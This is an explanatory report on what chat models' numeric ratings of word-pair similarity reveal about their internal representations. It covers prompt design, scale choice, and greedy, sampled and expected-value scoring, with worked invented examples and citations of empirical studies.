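# What a chat model's numeric ratings show about its internal representations of meaning

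## How a chat model turns a question into a number

A numeric rating is the number a language model gives when asked to place a word, a pair of words or a sentence on a fixed scale. Psychologists have collected such ratings from people for decades because they can't directly observe how a person organises meanings. More recently, researchers have begun asking chat models the same questions. Some treat the answers as evidence of how the model represents meaning, while others hold that they show only that the model is good at rating things. Knowing how the model produces the number makes this disagreement easier to follow.

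In an invented study that later sections also use, a researcher gives a chat model a system instruction, which is text placed before the conversation to set the model's role and manner of answering: "You are a participant in a language study. Reply with one number." The researcher then asks how similar in meaning *coast* and *shore* are, on a scale from 1 (nothing in common) to 7 (the same meaning). The researcher sets a parameter called temperature to 0, and the model returns 6.

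Real studies use much the same procedure. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) reports metaphor ratings from OpenAI's GPT models, which were run at temperature 0, told to give only the rating, and limited to one-token replies. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, also used temperature 0 and gave GPT-4 nearly the same instructions as human raters. Word pairs are common items. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had models rate on a scale from 0 to 100 every ordered pair among 67 words, which makes 4,489 questions.

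### From the question to the hidden states

Software first joins the system instruction and the question into one text, with markers to show whose turn it is. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 128 thousand tokens. The word "picture" is one token, while "picnic" is split into two, "pic" and "nic".

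Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, learned in training, and the lists for the prompt's tokens enter the first layer of the network. At each position in the text, the layer's attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small network then transforms the result. The resulting list is the token's hidden state at that layer, and it becomes the input to the next layer. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examines eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A prompt of 60 tokens therefore produces 1,920 hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B, or nearly eight million numbers, before the model answers.

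In chat models of this type, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the question names *coast* first, the hidden states at *coast* cannot contain any information about the *shore* that follows. The model has to compare the two words at *shore* or later, and the result has to reach the last position in the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from there.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traces how five open models produce ratings from 1 to 5 on tasks that include sentence similarity. The researchers found that a judgment forms in the middle to late layers and that the last layers convert it into a number token. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, some internal features were active from layer 25 onwards on every prompt and seemed to mark only that the answer would be a number. Others varied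 with the rating. The researchers interpreted these features by hand, so this part of their account is more tentative than the rest.

### From the hidden states to the digit

At the last position the model converts the final hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be of any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

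P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Suppose that "6" has a score of 12, "7" has 11, "5" has 10, and every other token has a score low enough to ignore. The probabilities then depend on T as follows.

| Temperature | "6" | "7" | "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
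| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Temperature changes how much more probable the top token is than the others, but not the order of the tokens. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. A researcher who sees a 6 can't tell how close the model came to answering 7, which matters for interpreting the rating. Conde and colleagues warn that many commercial models' answers still vary a little at temperature 0.

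When a chat model is clearly instructed to answer with a digit, it assigns almost all of the probability to digits, so ignoring other possible answers changes little. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which models graded summaries with a single digit from 1 to 5. In every run, the five digits together received at least 0.9997 of the probability.

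### What chat tuning adds

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the question about *coast* and *shore*, it might produce a number, or it might equally produce a second survey question, since survey questions often come in lists. Chat tuning trains the model further on examples of questions and answers, which adjusts its weights so that it tends to reply to requests. It also makes the model tend to follow meta-instructions, such as "Reply with one number", which concern how to answer.

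Researchers must do more to get a rating from a base model than from a chat-tuned one. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) simply instructed the chat-tuned models to answer with a single number from 1 to 6. For the base models, it replaced that instruction with four example ratings from an unrelated survey and ended the prompt with "Rating (1-6):" followed by a space. With this kind of prompt, a base model can give ratings too. The first study discarded 40 ratings from the base version of Google's Gemma 4, compared with 23 of 1,260 from the tuned version.

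There is less agreement on whether tuning also changes what the model represents. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that tuning does not change where factual knowledge is stored, but does adapt the base model's representations of that knowledge and add new ones. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found that tuning preserved the components that resolve conflicts between the prompt and what the model learned in training, in three model families. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), however, cites work in which tuning altered attention and rotated internal representations towards users' tasks, and treats this as a deep change.

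*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) suggests how both could be right. The base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations on ordinary web text, but on instructions they diverged in the later layers. A rating prompt is an instruction, and Feldhus and colleagues saw ratings form in the later layers. So the 6 is mainly evidence about the chat-tuned model, and applying it to the base model would need a separate argument.

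### Hidden states as vectors

A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point. With 4,096 numbers the arrow lives in a space that nobody can picture, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two arrows and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If *coast* is (3, 4) and *shore* is (4, 3), multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If *lawyer* is (−4, 3), the same calculation with *coast* gives −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the arrows are at right angles. A cosine of 1 means two arrows point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

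Real hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone, as if the same large vector had been added to each of them. In the same example, adding (10, 10) to all three vectors raises the cosine of *coast* and *lawyer* from 0 to 0.95, though nothing about either word has changed. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore subtracted the average vector of their vocabulary before comparing words. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) points out another weakness, that the cosine counts every dimension, whether or not it is relevant to the pair.

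If a vector carries information about a word's meaning, someone who had only the vector could work out something about what the word means, such as that a coast is a place, or that it is more like a shore than like a lawyer. Researchers test this with the cosine similarity between vectors, or with a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from hidden states.

But a vector can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Feldhus and colleagues caution about one of their own analyses that later layers may not use what an outsider can decode from a middle layer. This report uses the term *internal semantic representation* only for information about meaning that the hidden states carry and the model uses. It is much harder to show that the model uses the information than that the hidden states carry it. Even if the vectors for *coast* and *shore* have a cosine of 0.96, the model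 may never compute anything like that cosine when producing the 6.

### Two readings of the 6

One interpretation, the representational reading, is that the 6 reflects how the model represents the two words. On this reading, something in the hidden states places *coast* close to *shore*, and the rating is a coarse measure of that closeness. Ogg and colleagues take a similar approach. Psychologists use similarity ratings because they can't access a participant's internal representations, and experimenters have the same problem with many leading models. They can therefore use ratings as a substitute for the hidden-state vectors.

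The proficiency reading is a weaker claim. On this reading, the 6 shows only evaluative proficiency, which is skill at giving the rating a competent rater would give, however the model arrives at it. The model could arrive at it in at least three ways.

One alternative explanation is that the model relies on learned facts about words. A thesaurus lists *shore* under *coast*, and a model could answer from that entry much as a student can report that two foreign words are synonyms without being able to use either. This is the hardest alternative to distinguish from the view that ratings reflect internal representations of meaning, because a stored fact about synonyms is itself information about meaning. But that fact covers only one pair of words and doesn't establish how *coast* relates to *cliff* or *harbour*.

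The model may also have seen the answer. *Coast* and *shore* belong to a famous set of 30 noun pairs that the psychologists Miller and Charles had 38 students rate in a study published in 1991. *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, a 1995 paper by Resnik, lists the pair's mean score as 3.70 on a scale from 0 to 4, and as 3.5 in Resnik's own replication with ten people. Converted to a scale from 1 to 7, these scores are 6.55 and 6.25. A model that had memorised them could produce a rating just by converting one to the new scale and rounding it.

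*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models could recall the items of four widely used psychological questionnaires and understood the scoring schemes. This does not show that any of them has memorised a row of word-pair ratings. Trott checked for contamination in a different set of ratings, which measure how much a word's sound or form resembles its meaning, and judged it unlikely to explain GPT-4's results. In the invented study, memorisation remains a possible explanation until the researcher tries word pairs that nobody has published.

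Finally there are habits of answering. A model that leans towards 6 whatever the item will sometimes be right. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, offer a way to separate such leanings from judgments about particular words. They collected 74.9 million ratings of single words from ten chat-tuned models and split each rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + what all models share about the word + the model's general offset + the model's own deviation on that word + noise

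The shared part accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average and the word-specific deviations for 16.9%, which leaves about half to general offsets and noise. Habits therefore do affect the ratings, and one rating from one model is not enough to tell how much of it is habit. But habit leaves much of the variance unexplained, because the shared part and the deviations both differ from word to word, and a uniform lean towards high numbers cannot produce such differences.

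### What each reading predicts

The readings agree about the 6. They come apart, to some extent, when the researcher changes something.

If a rating reflects a stable representation, it should stay about the same when the question is paraphrased without changing its meaning. A rating that comes from a habit tied to certain phrases may shift, and a memorized rating may appear only when the prompt resembles the original study. But a rating based on learned facts should also survive a paraphrase, so stability alone does not show that a rating reflects a representation. Some changes of wording should also change the rating. When people rated word pairs under the instructions of *SimLex-999* (2014), which separate similarity from mere association, their mean rating was 4.07, compared with 5.91 under the looser guidelines of an earlier dataset. *Coast* and *sailor* are associated but not similar,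 so a model that gave the pair the same rating under both sets of instructions would be failing to distinguish the two questions.

Changing the scale is a sharper test of whether a rating reflects an internal representation of meaning. If it does, the number should change with the scale, but the pairs should keep their order of similarity. A 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 is five sixths of the way up, which is about 83 on a scale from 1 to 100. If the researcher reverses the 7-point scale, so that 1 means "the same meaning", the answer should become 2. A model that tends to produce the digit 6 would still answer 6, and a model that is recalling a score might do best on the scale originally used for that score. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) examines more generally how much the format, range and sign of a scale alter the scores that models give.

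Failure on this test is harder to interpret than success. Feldhus and colleagues showed Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers do not necessarily contradict each other, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but both understate the similarity. The researchers trace such mismatches to the late components that turn a judgment into a particular kind of answer. If they are right, a rating can change with the answer format even when the model's underlying judgment does not.

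The representational reading predicts that pairs with closer hidden-state vectors will get higher ratings, and that moving the vector for *shore* towards *lawyer* will lower the rating of 6. The proficiency reading predicts neither, but hidden states still matter under it because everything the model does passes through them, including recalling a memorized rating such as 3.70. Showing that a rating changes when some hidden state is disturbed therefore establishes very little. To distinguish the two readings, an experiment has to alter information about meaning and leave the rest of the task intact.

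Evidence from a related task suggests that a model's behaviour can contain recoverable information about its internal geometry. Schiekiera and colleagues had eight chat-tuned models repeatedly pick, from 16 words, the two most related to a given word. Similarities computed from these choices predicted the hidden-state similarities of words held out from the analysis, and they added predictive information beyond that in standard word vectors and the other models' hidden states. However, the study aggregated word choices over more than a million trials per model, and a single rating from 1 to 7 can carry far less of this information.

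To give a rating, a model must have the information to make a judgment and also be able to report that judgment. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, observed that a prompt tests both at once. Some researchers therefore regard a prompted rating as a cautious measure, meaning they expect it to understate what a model represents. A model's failure on it does not prove that the representation is absent.

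## Writing the instruction and choosing the scale

In the invented study, the researcher gave the model the role of "participant" and told it to answer with a single number on a scale from 1 to 7, with a label at each end. The model gave *coast* and *shore* a 6. Changing any of the researcher's choices can change the rating, and some changes also alter what the rating measures.

### The role

If the human ratings came from ordinary participants, it may make sense to ask the model to answer as one. Asking it to answer as an expert could also help, because an expert may attend more closely to the property under study. But experts draw distinctions that other people ignore. A lexicographer might rate *coast* and *shore* as less similar in meaning than most people would, because a lake has a shore but no coast. That rating would be reasonable, but the lexicographer would be answering a slightly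 different question from the one the participants answered.

Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, tried both kinds of role on five chat models. Each model had to pick the more acceptable sentence from each of 1,184 pairs, 50 times per pair, and the researchers compared its choices with those of 307 English speakers. One prompt addressed the model as a linguist and gave long instructions. A second, much shorter prompt called it a participant in an experiment. The last used the short wording but put it in the system instruction, leaving only the two sentences in the user's message. The table shows how far each model's distribution of accuracy across types of grammatical phenomenon was from the human distribution, with 0 meaning the two were identical.

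| Model | Participant, short | Participant, short, in system instruction | Linguist, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4o | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.042 |

No wording was best for every model. Moving the short instruction never changed a distance by more than 0.005, so placement looks unimportant here. The effect of role is harder to judge because the linguist prompt was also longer. The models also chose between sentences instead of rating them, so the study can't rule out an effect of role on ratings. A role that makes a model stricter about everything could lower every rating on a scale from 1 to 7 without changing any of its choices.

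Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had an early version of ChatGPT rate summaries and conversational replies. They put a persona before the instruction, either a human annotator or a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The persona made the model's ratings correlate significantly less with human ones when the model gave only a number, but it made little difference when the model also had to explain the number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had GPT-5.2 rate its confidence in its own answers as a calibrated forecaster, and this role had a negligible effect.

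An easy way to check a role's effect is to run the same word pairs without it. If the role raises or lowers all the ratings together, the ranking of the pairs stays the same. If it changes the ranking, it has either changed the question or added noise.

### The human participants' instructions

Giving the model the same instructions as the human participants rules out a difference in wording as the reason for any disagreement between them. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) did this with the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, two collections of human word ratings. It reused the original questions, including their definitions and scales, and added one sentence asking for only the number.

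The instruction given to human raters can't always be copied exactly. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), people had rated tweets by moving a slider, so the researchers asked the models for a number from 0 to 100. They also told the models to answer even if unsure, and not to explain, since the participants had given no explanations. Gemma-2b, a small model, still left 390 ratings missing when given one tweet at a time. Missing ratings are an easy warning sign to spot, but they do more damage if they fall on particular kinds of item, because the remaining ratings no longer represent the whole set. Conde and colleagues have seen models skip a taboo word in a list and continue rating, which attaches every later rating to the wrong word.

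People and models may interpret the same question differently. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded scenarios so that their meaning changed. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, Llama 3.1's by 1.18 and GPT-4's by only 0.42. A researcher who saw only GPT-4's ratings might have mistaken their stability for reliability. Researchers can therefore check that a model responds to the question by including one change that should affect the ratings, such as asking how strongly two words are associated instead of how similar they are.

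### Meta-instructions

Conde and colleagues warn that without an instruction like "Reply with one number", a model may add comments on the word or the task, and a program then has to find the rating among them. Such an instruction can also change the ratings themselves, even when it barely changes the format of the answers. Chiang and Lee compared a prompt ending in "score only" with one that asked an open question, such as how coherent a summary was on a given scale. ChatGPT mostly answered the open question with a bare number too, but its ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings for coherence (0.46, against 0.344 with "score only") and fluency (0.477 against 0.361), and slightly less for relevance (0.324 against 0.353). The size of these effects may not carry over to current models.

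In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions between two experiments. Four chat models rated 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and slang, from 1 to 10 on 40 questions each. In the first experiment the models got the same instruction as the human participants. In the second, the prompt also required a one-sentence justification and forbade numbers outside the scale.

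The researchers measured agreement between human and model ratings with ordinary correlation and with representational similarity analysis. For the similarity analysis, they used the ratings rather than hidden states. They treated each sentence as a list of 40 ratings and compared the distances between sentences in the human ratings with the corresponding distances in the model's.

| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Distances, first prompt | Distances, second prompt |
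|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The extra instructions made little difference for three models. For Llama, the smallest, agreement on the ratings held steady but agreement on the distances fell sharply. Anyone who checked only the ratings would have thought the new wording was harmless. But the wording may not explain the whole drop.

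The models ran at their default settings, which usually include random sampling. Within most sentence categories, Llama's distances already agreed poorly with the human distances under the first prompt.

Telling a model to "use the whole scale" is meant to keep its ratings from bunching together. Conde and colleagues warn that a model may keep its answers between 2 and 4 on a 5-point scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models that graded mathematical solutions from 1 to 10 gave scores mostly near 10, while two GPT-OSS models spread theirs out. Rewording the instruction may not prevent bunching. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested 28 scoring templates on models that judged whether a task had succeeded, and the scores stayed near the top of the scale under almost all of them.

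If the model does follow the new instruction, its ratings can still be hard to interpret. Suppose three word pairs get 5, 6 and 6 at first, then 2, 5 and 7 under the new instruction. The model may already have represented a difference between the last two pairs that the first ratings didn't show, or it may have produced one because it was told to vary its ratings more. The wider spread doesn't show which happened, since the researcher asked for it. A better test is whether the same pairs get different ratings again when the instruction is paraphrased.

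Other meta-instructions raise the same difficulty. They remove noise from the format, but they also specify part of the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. If a model is told to "always answer, even if unsure", its rating no longer shows that it had any basis for a judgment. If it is told to "answer as a typical participant would", agreement with people is the task itself, and the model could achieve it by knowing how people fill in questionnaires. Such agreement would still be evaluative proficiency, whatever produced it. "Reply with one number" is less of a problem, because it requires a number without favouring 6 over 2.

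A confusing meta-instruction can make a model look worse than it is, but an instruction that spells out the desired pattern of answers can make it look better. Calling a prompted rating a cautious measure is therefore misleading here, because it implies that the rating errs only by making the model look worse.

### Labels for the end points

If a prompt gives only a scale from 1 to 7, the model has to infer what the ends mean. Conde and colleagues label both ends and, in their prompt for concreteness, add example words: *bat* and *blackbird* for a 5, *hope* and *although* for a 1. Examples help prevent ratings from clustering in a narrow part of the scale, but they also influence the answers, so Conde and colleagues advise testing prompts with and without examples against human ratings. For word pairs, an example such as *car* and *automobile* at 7 would also indicate how strictly to judge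 sameness of meaning.

The numbers on a scale can affect how raters interpret it. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* cites a 1991 experiment in which people used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10, although the verbal labels were the same. People took negative numbers to mean the opposite of a quality, not just its absence. The five models in the 2026 study behaved somewhat similarly when they rated toxicity. They seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even where it was the midpoint, and so put many more texts in the highest category. Similarity ratings have the same problem, because a model using a scale from −3 to +3 might reserve the negative numbers for opposites such as *hot* and *cold* and give unrelated words a 0. A scale from 1 to 7 with "nothing in common" at the bottom avoids this.

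Reversing the question is one way to catch a poor set of labels or a model that ignores them. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored 56 models on questionnaire items worded in favour of a trait and on items worded against it. A consistent respondent would get the same trait score from both. The study attributes the gaps it found to response bias, which it calculates as half the gap. Suppose a model uses a scale from 1 to 7 and rates the similarity of *coast* and *shore* at 6, then their difference in meaning at 3. Reversed, the 3 becomes a 5. As fractions of the scale, the two answers are 0.83 and 0.67, so the estimate of similarity is 0.75 and the bias towards high numbers is 0.08.

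*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) went further and randomly assigned six agreement labels to the numerals 1 to 6 on every run. "Strongly agree" could be a 2 on one run and a 5 on the next. A preference for the digit 5 then averages out across the labels, while a judgment stays with its label whichever digit that label is given. The drawback is that the model sees a scrambled scale, which a human participant normally wouldn't.

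### The range

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same 150 items on all three scales. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers.

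The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement between the average human rating and the average model rating. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater consistently gives higher ratings than another. If people rate three items 0, 2 and 4 and a model rates them 1, 3 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation in the form used here is 0.89.

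| Scale | All six tasks | Sentence similarity only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 |

Across all tasks, agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale. On sentence similarity, the task closest to rating word pairs, agreement was higher on 0–100, but a gap of 0.023 with only 25 sentence pairs is weak evidence for either scale. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the 0–5 result doesn't show that six whole numbers are enough. The sentence similarity prompt listed shared vocabulary and sentence structure among the things to consider, so those ratings were not of meaning alone.

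Dai and Wang studied a different kind of rating, a model's confidence in its answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, 94.2% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five, though only 21 of the 101 available numbers are. The three numbers it used most made up 85.3% of its ratings. Multiples of five were less common on scales with unusual ranges, but they still made up 76.8% of the ratings on a scale from 0 to 73. On a scale from 3 to 38, 8.6% of the answers fell clearly outside the permitted range.

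A scale from 0 to 20 gave higher metacognitive efficiency than a scale from 0 to 100 for all seven models in that comparison. Metacognitive efficiency measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it does the task. A value of 1 means that the ratings capture all the available information. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 on the 0 to 100 scale to 0.95 on the 0 to 20 scale, and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 did worse than 0 to 20.

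This doesn't contradict the results of Li and colleagues, who measured agreement with people. It also doesn't show that 0–20 is best for word meaning, because similarity ratings have no right answers of the kind this measure requires. The tendency to give round numbers probably does carry over to ratings of meaning. Conde and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give whole numbers when it estimated the age at which people learn a word, even when decimals were allowed and it had been further trained on ratings that contained them. A 100-point scale can therefore be much coarser than it looks, and counting the distinct numbers a model uses will reveal this.

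How much does the choice matter overall? *Change the Number, Change the Answer* crossed whole-number and decimal answers, four ranges and signed and unsigned scales, giving 16 scales in all. To compare them it converted each rating r to a fraction of its scale:

z = (r − lowest point) / (highest point − lowest point)

Changing one feature of the scale moved z by about 0.10 on average, and about one text in five switched between the low, middle and high thirds. Some of this is rounding, because a 3-point scale allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. But changing the range still moved scores by 0.068 when the models could use decimals, compared with 0.128 when they could not. The effect was much larger for toxicity, where 29% to 40% of texts switched category depending on the feature changed, than for sentiment, where 8% to 10% did. Detailed scoring criteria did not help, which suggests that the changes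 come more from turning a judgment into a number than from a vague question.

Some ratings are less sensitive. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had models rate qualities such as the effort a task took them, from 1 to 10. They report that the ratings held steady when words replaced the numbers, and when the model rated one quality at a time instead of all together. These were self-assessments, so they are weak evidence that ratings of word pairs are stable, but they do show that researchers should test for instability rather than assume it.

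### The number first or the reasons first

Asking for reasons before the number lets the model work through the comparison. Asking for the number first, or alone, takes less compute and is closer to what most human raters do. The evidence is mixed on which approach gives better ratings.

In Chiang and Lee's experiments, asking for a number and then an explanation, or an analysis and then a number, generally matched or beat asking for a number alone. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.344 for a number alone, 0.557 for a number followed by an explanation, and 0.635 for an analysis followed by a number. For relevance, the correlation was higher with the number first (0.509) than with the analysis first (0.444). When the number comes first, the request for an explanation can still change it as any other wording in the prompt can, even though the model hasn't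 yet written the explanation.

Later results are mixed. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. Putting the score first also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most models became less consistent when they gave no reasons, though on harder comparisons a few strong ones stayed as consistent or became more so.

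In a study of representation, how the model arrives at a rating matters as well as whether the rating agrees with people's. If the model first writes that a coast and a shore are both land beside water, the 6 it then gives depends partly on that sentence. The rating may reflect the stated facts more than any closeness between the two words in the hidden states. Asking for the number immediately reduces this risk, so it is the better default, and asking for reasons first can be a separate condition. The same concern applies to models that reason before answering, since their reasoning can affect the rating even when the visible reply is a single digit.

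### What happens to the 6

Suppose the researcher now asks about *coast* and *shore* in two roles and on three scales, and accepts only whole numbers. On the longest scale, the model uses only multiples of five. These answers are invented, and the brackets show each one as a fraction of the scale.

| Role | 1–7 | 0–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 6 (0.83) | 5 (1.00) | 90 (0.90) |
| Lexicographer | 5 (0.67) | 4 (0.80) | 75 (0.75) |

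Rounding could explain why the participant's answers look inconsistent. A single judgment of 0.91 would round to 6 on the first scale, 5 on the second and 90 on the third. A judgment of 0.74 would produce all three of the lexicographer's answers. But rounding can't explain the difference between the roles. If the model rounds to the nearest available number, the participant's answers require a judgment of at least 0.90 and the lexicographer's require one below 0.75.

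So the model has no single similarity rating for *coast* and *shore*. The 6 depends on the role, the scale and the wording as well as the pair. The ratings may still reflect something more stable. If *coast* and *cliff* get a lower rating than *coast* and *shore* in every cell of the table, the order of the two pairs has stayed the same while the numbers changed. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* found this pattern for its GPT-OSS models, which ranked mathematical solutions in nearly the same order under three different prompts, with correlations above 0.9, even though the level of the scores changed. If the order of the word pairs changed with the role, the researcher would have to say which question the model was answering in each role before drawing any conclusion about meaning.

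### Varying the wording and the scale

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) shows that varying the instruction in this way is practical. The researchers wrote eight versions of the instruction for ratings from 0 to 100, had the models answer as insiders or outsiders to the group that speaks Straattaal, and ran every prompt five times, for a total of 1,440 responses per model.

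1. Start from the human participants' instruction and scale. Before collecting any ratings, list which changes should leave the answer alone, such as a paraphrase, and which may properly alter it, such as a lexicographer's role.
2. Write several paraphrases, and change the role, the placement and the meta-instructions one at a time. If two things change together, their effects can't be separated.
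3. Add at least one other scale. If the human scale runs from 1 to 7, a scale from 0 to 20 is a reasonable companion, being finer without offering as many round numbers as 0 to 100. Include a reversed question on some of the pairs.
4. Ask for one rating per conversation. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a prompt requested several ratings at once, the order of the criteria affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. If a list is unavoidable, run it in two orders. Conde and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.96 between the orders as a likely sign that the answers depend on one another.
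5. Repeat some prompts unchanged, to learn how much the ratings vary when nothing has changed. Keep a count of missing and out-of-range answers for each version.
6. Convert every rating to a fraction of its scale, and compare two conditions by averaging the absolute difference between their fractions over all pairs. Also compute the rank correlation between the conditions, since the level can move while the order holds.
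7. If human ratings help to choose the wording, choose it on some of the pairs and report agreement on the others. The best of eight prompts will look better than it is on the pairs that selected it.

The report should then give the range as well as the average, and separate the results of conditions that use different questions. For *coast* and *shore*, the average is 0.91 when the model answers as a participant, with a range from 0.83 to 1.00 over three scales, and 0.74 when it answers as a lexicographer, with a range from 0.67 to 0.80. Combining the two roles would give an average of 0.825, which falls outside both ranges.

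## Reading the score with greedy decoding, sampling or an average

In the invented study, the researcher recorded only the most probable digit for each question. For *coast* and *shore* at a temperature of 1, a 6 had a probability of 0.665, a 7 had 0.245 and a 5 had 0.090. Three common ways of turning those probabilities into a rating can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of words.

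Greedy decoding records the 6 and discards the rest. Sampling draws a digit at random according to the probabilities, so it would give a 6 about two times in three, a 7 about one time in four and a 5 about one time in eleven. The expected rating is an average of the scale's numbers, each weighted by its probability:

E = Σₖ k · P(k) / Σₖ P(k)

Here k stands for each number on the scale, and P(k) is the probability that the next token is k. Dividing by the total changes the result only if the model gave some probability to tokens that aren't on the scale. For *coast* and *shore*, the expected rating is (5 × 0.090) + (6 × 0.665) + (7 × 0.245) = 6.155.

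Averaging many sampled digits gives a number close to the expected rating, but the average converges slowly. A single sampled digit for this pair has a standard deviation of 0.56. Dividing that by the square root of the number of samples gives a standard error of the mean of 0.18 after ten samples and 0.06 after a hundred. A researcher who can see the probabilities can compute the expected rating from one call to the model, with no sampling error.

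### Working out an expected rating

*Can GPT replace human raters?* used this method for its metaphor ratings. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5-turbo's three most probable answers were 2, 3 and 1, with probabilities of 0.768, 0.195 and 0.037. The expected rating is therefore

(2 × 0.768) + (3 × 0.195) + (1 × 0.037) = 2.158

while greedy decoding gives 2. The study calls these three numbers log probabilities, but they must be ordinary probabilities, since they are positive and add up to 1. The logarithm of a probability is never above 0. (For 0.768 the natural logarithm is −0.264.) Many programming interfaces do return logarithms, and a researcher has to convert them back before using the formula.

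The study set the temperature to 0 and still got three different probabilities. At temperature 0 the top answer would have a probability of 1, so the interface must have reported the probabilities from before it applied the temperature. The expected rating changes with temperature, so a study should report which temperature its probabilities belong to. The differences are small for *coast* and *shore*, whose expected rating is 6.101 at a temperature of 0.5, 6.155 at 1 and 6.121 at 2.

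The study also collected only the three most probable tokens. This didn't affect the expected rating for "Evolution is a lottery", because the three probabilities add up to 1. But if a model gives 6, 7, 5 and 4 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the full expected rating is 5.9. Without the 4, the weighted sum drops to 5.5, and dividing by the remaining 0.9 gives 6.11, which is too high. Requesting enough tokens to cover the whole scale is better.

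Greedy decoding can hide large differences between items. In this invented example, all three pairs get a 6.

| Pair | Probabilities | Greedy digit | Expected rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *coast*, *shore* | 5: 0.090, 6: 0.665, 7: 0.245 | 6 | 6.155 | 0.56 |
| *coast*, *beach* | 4: 0.10, 5: 0.35, 6: 0.50, 7: 0.05 | 6 | 5.500 | 0.74 |
| *bank*, *shore* | 1: 0.45, 6: 0.55 | 6 | 3.750 | 2.49 |

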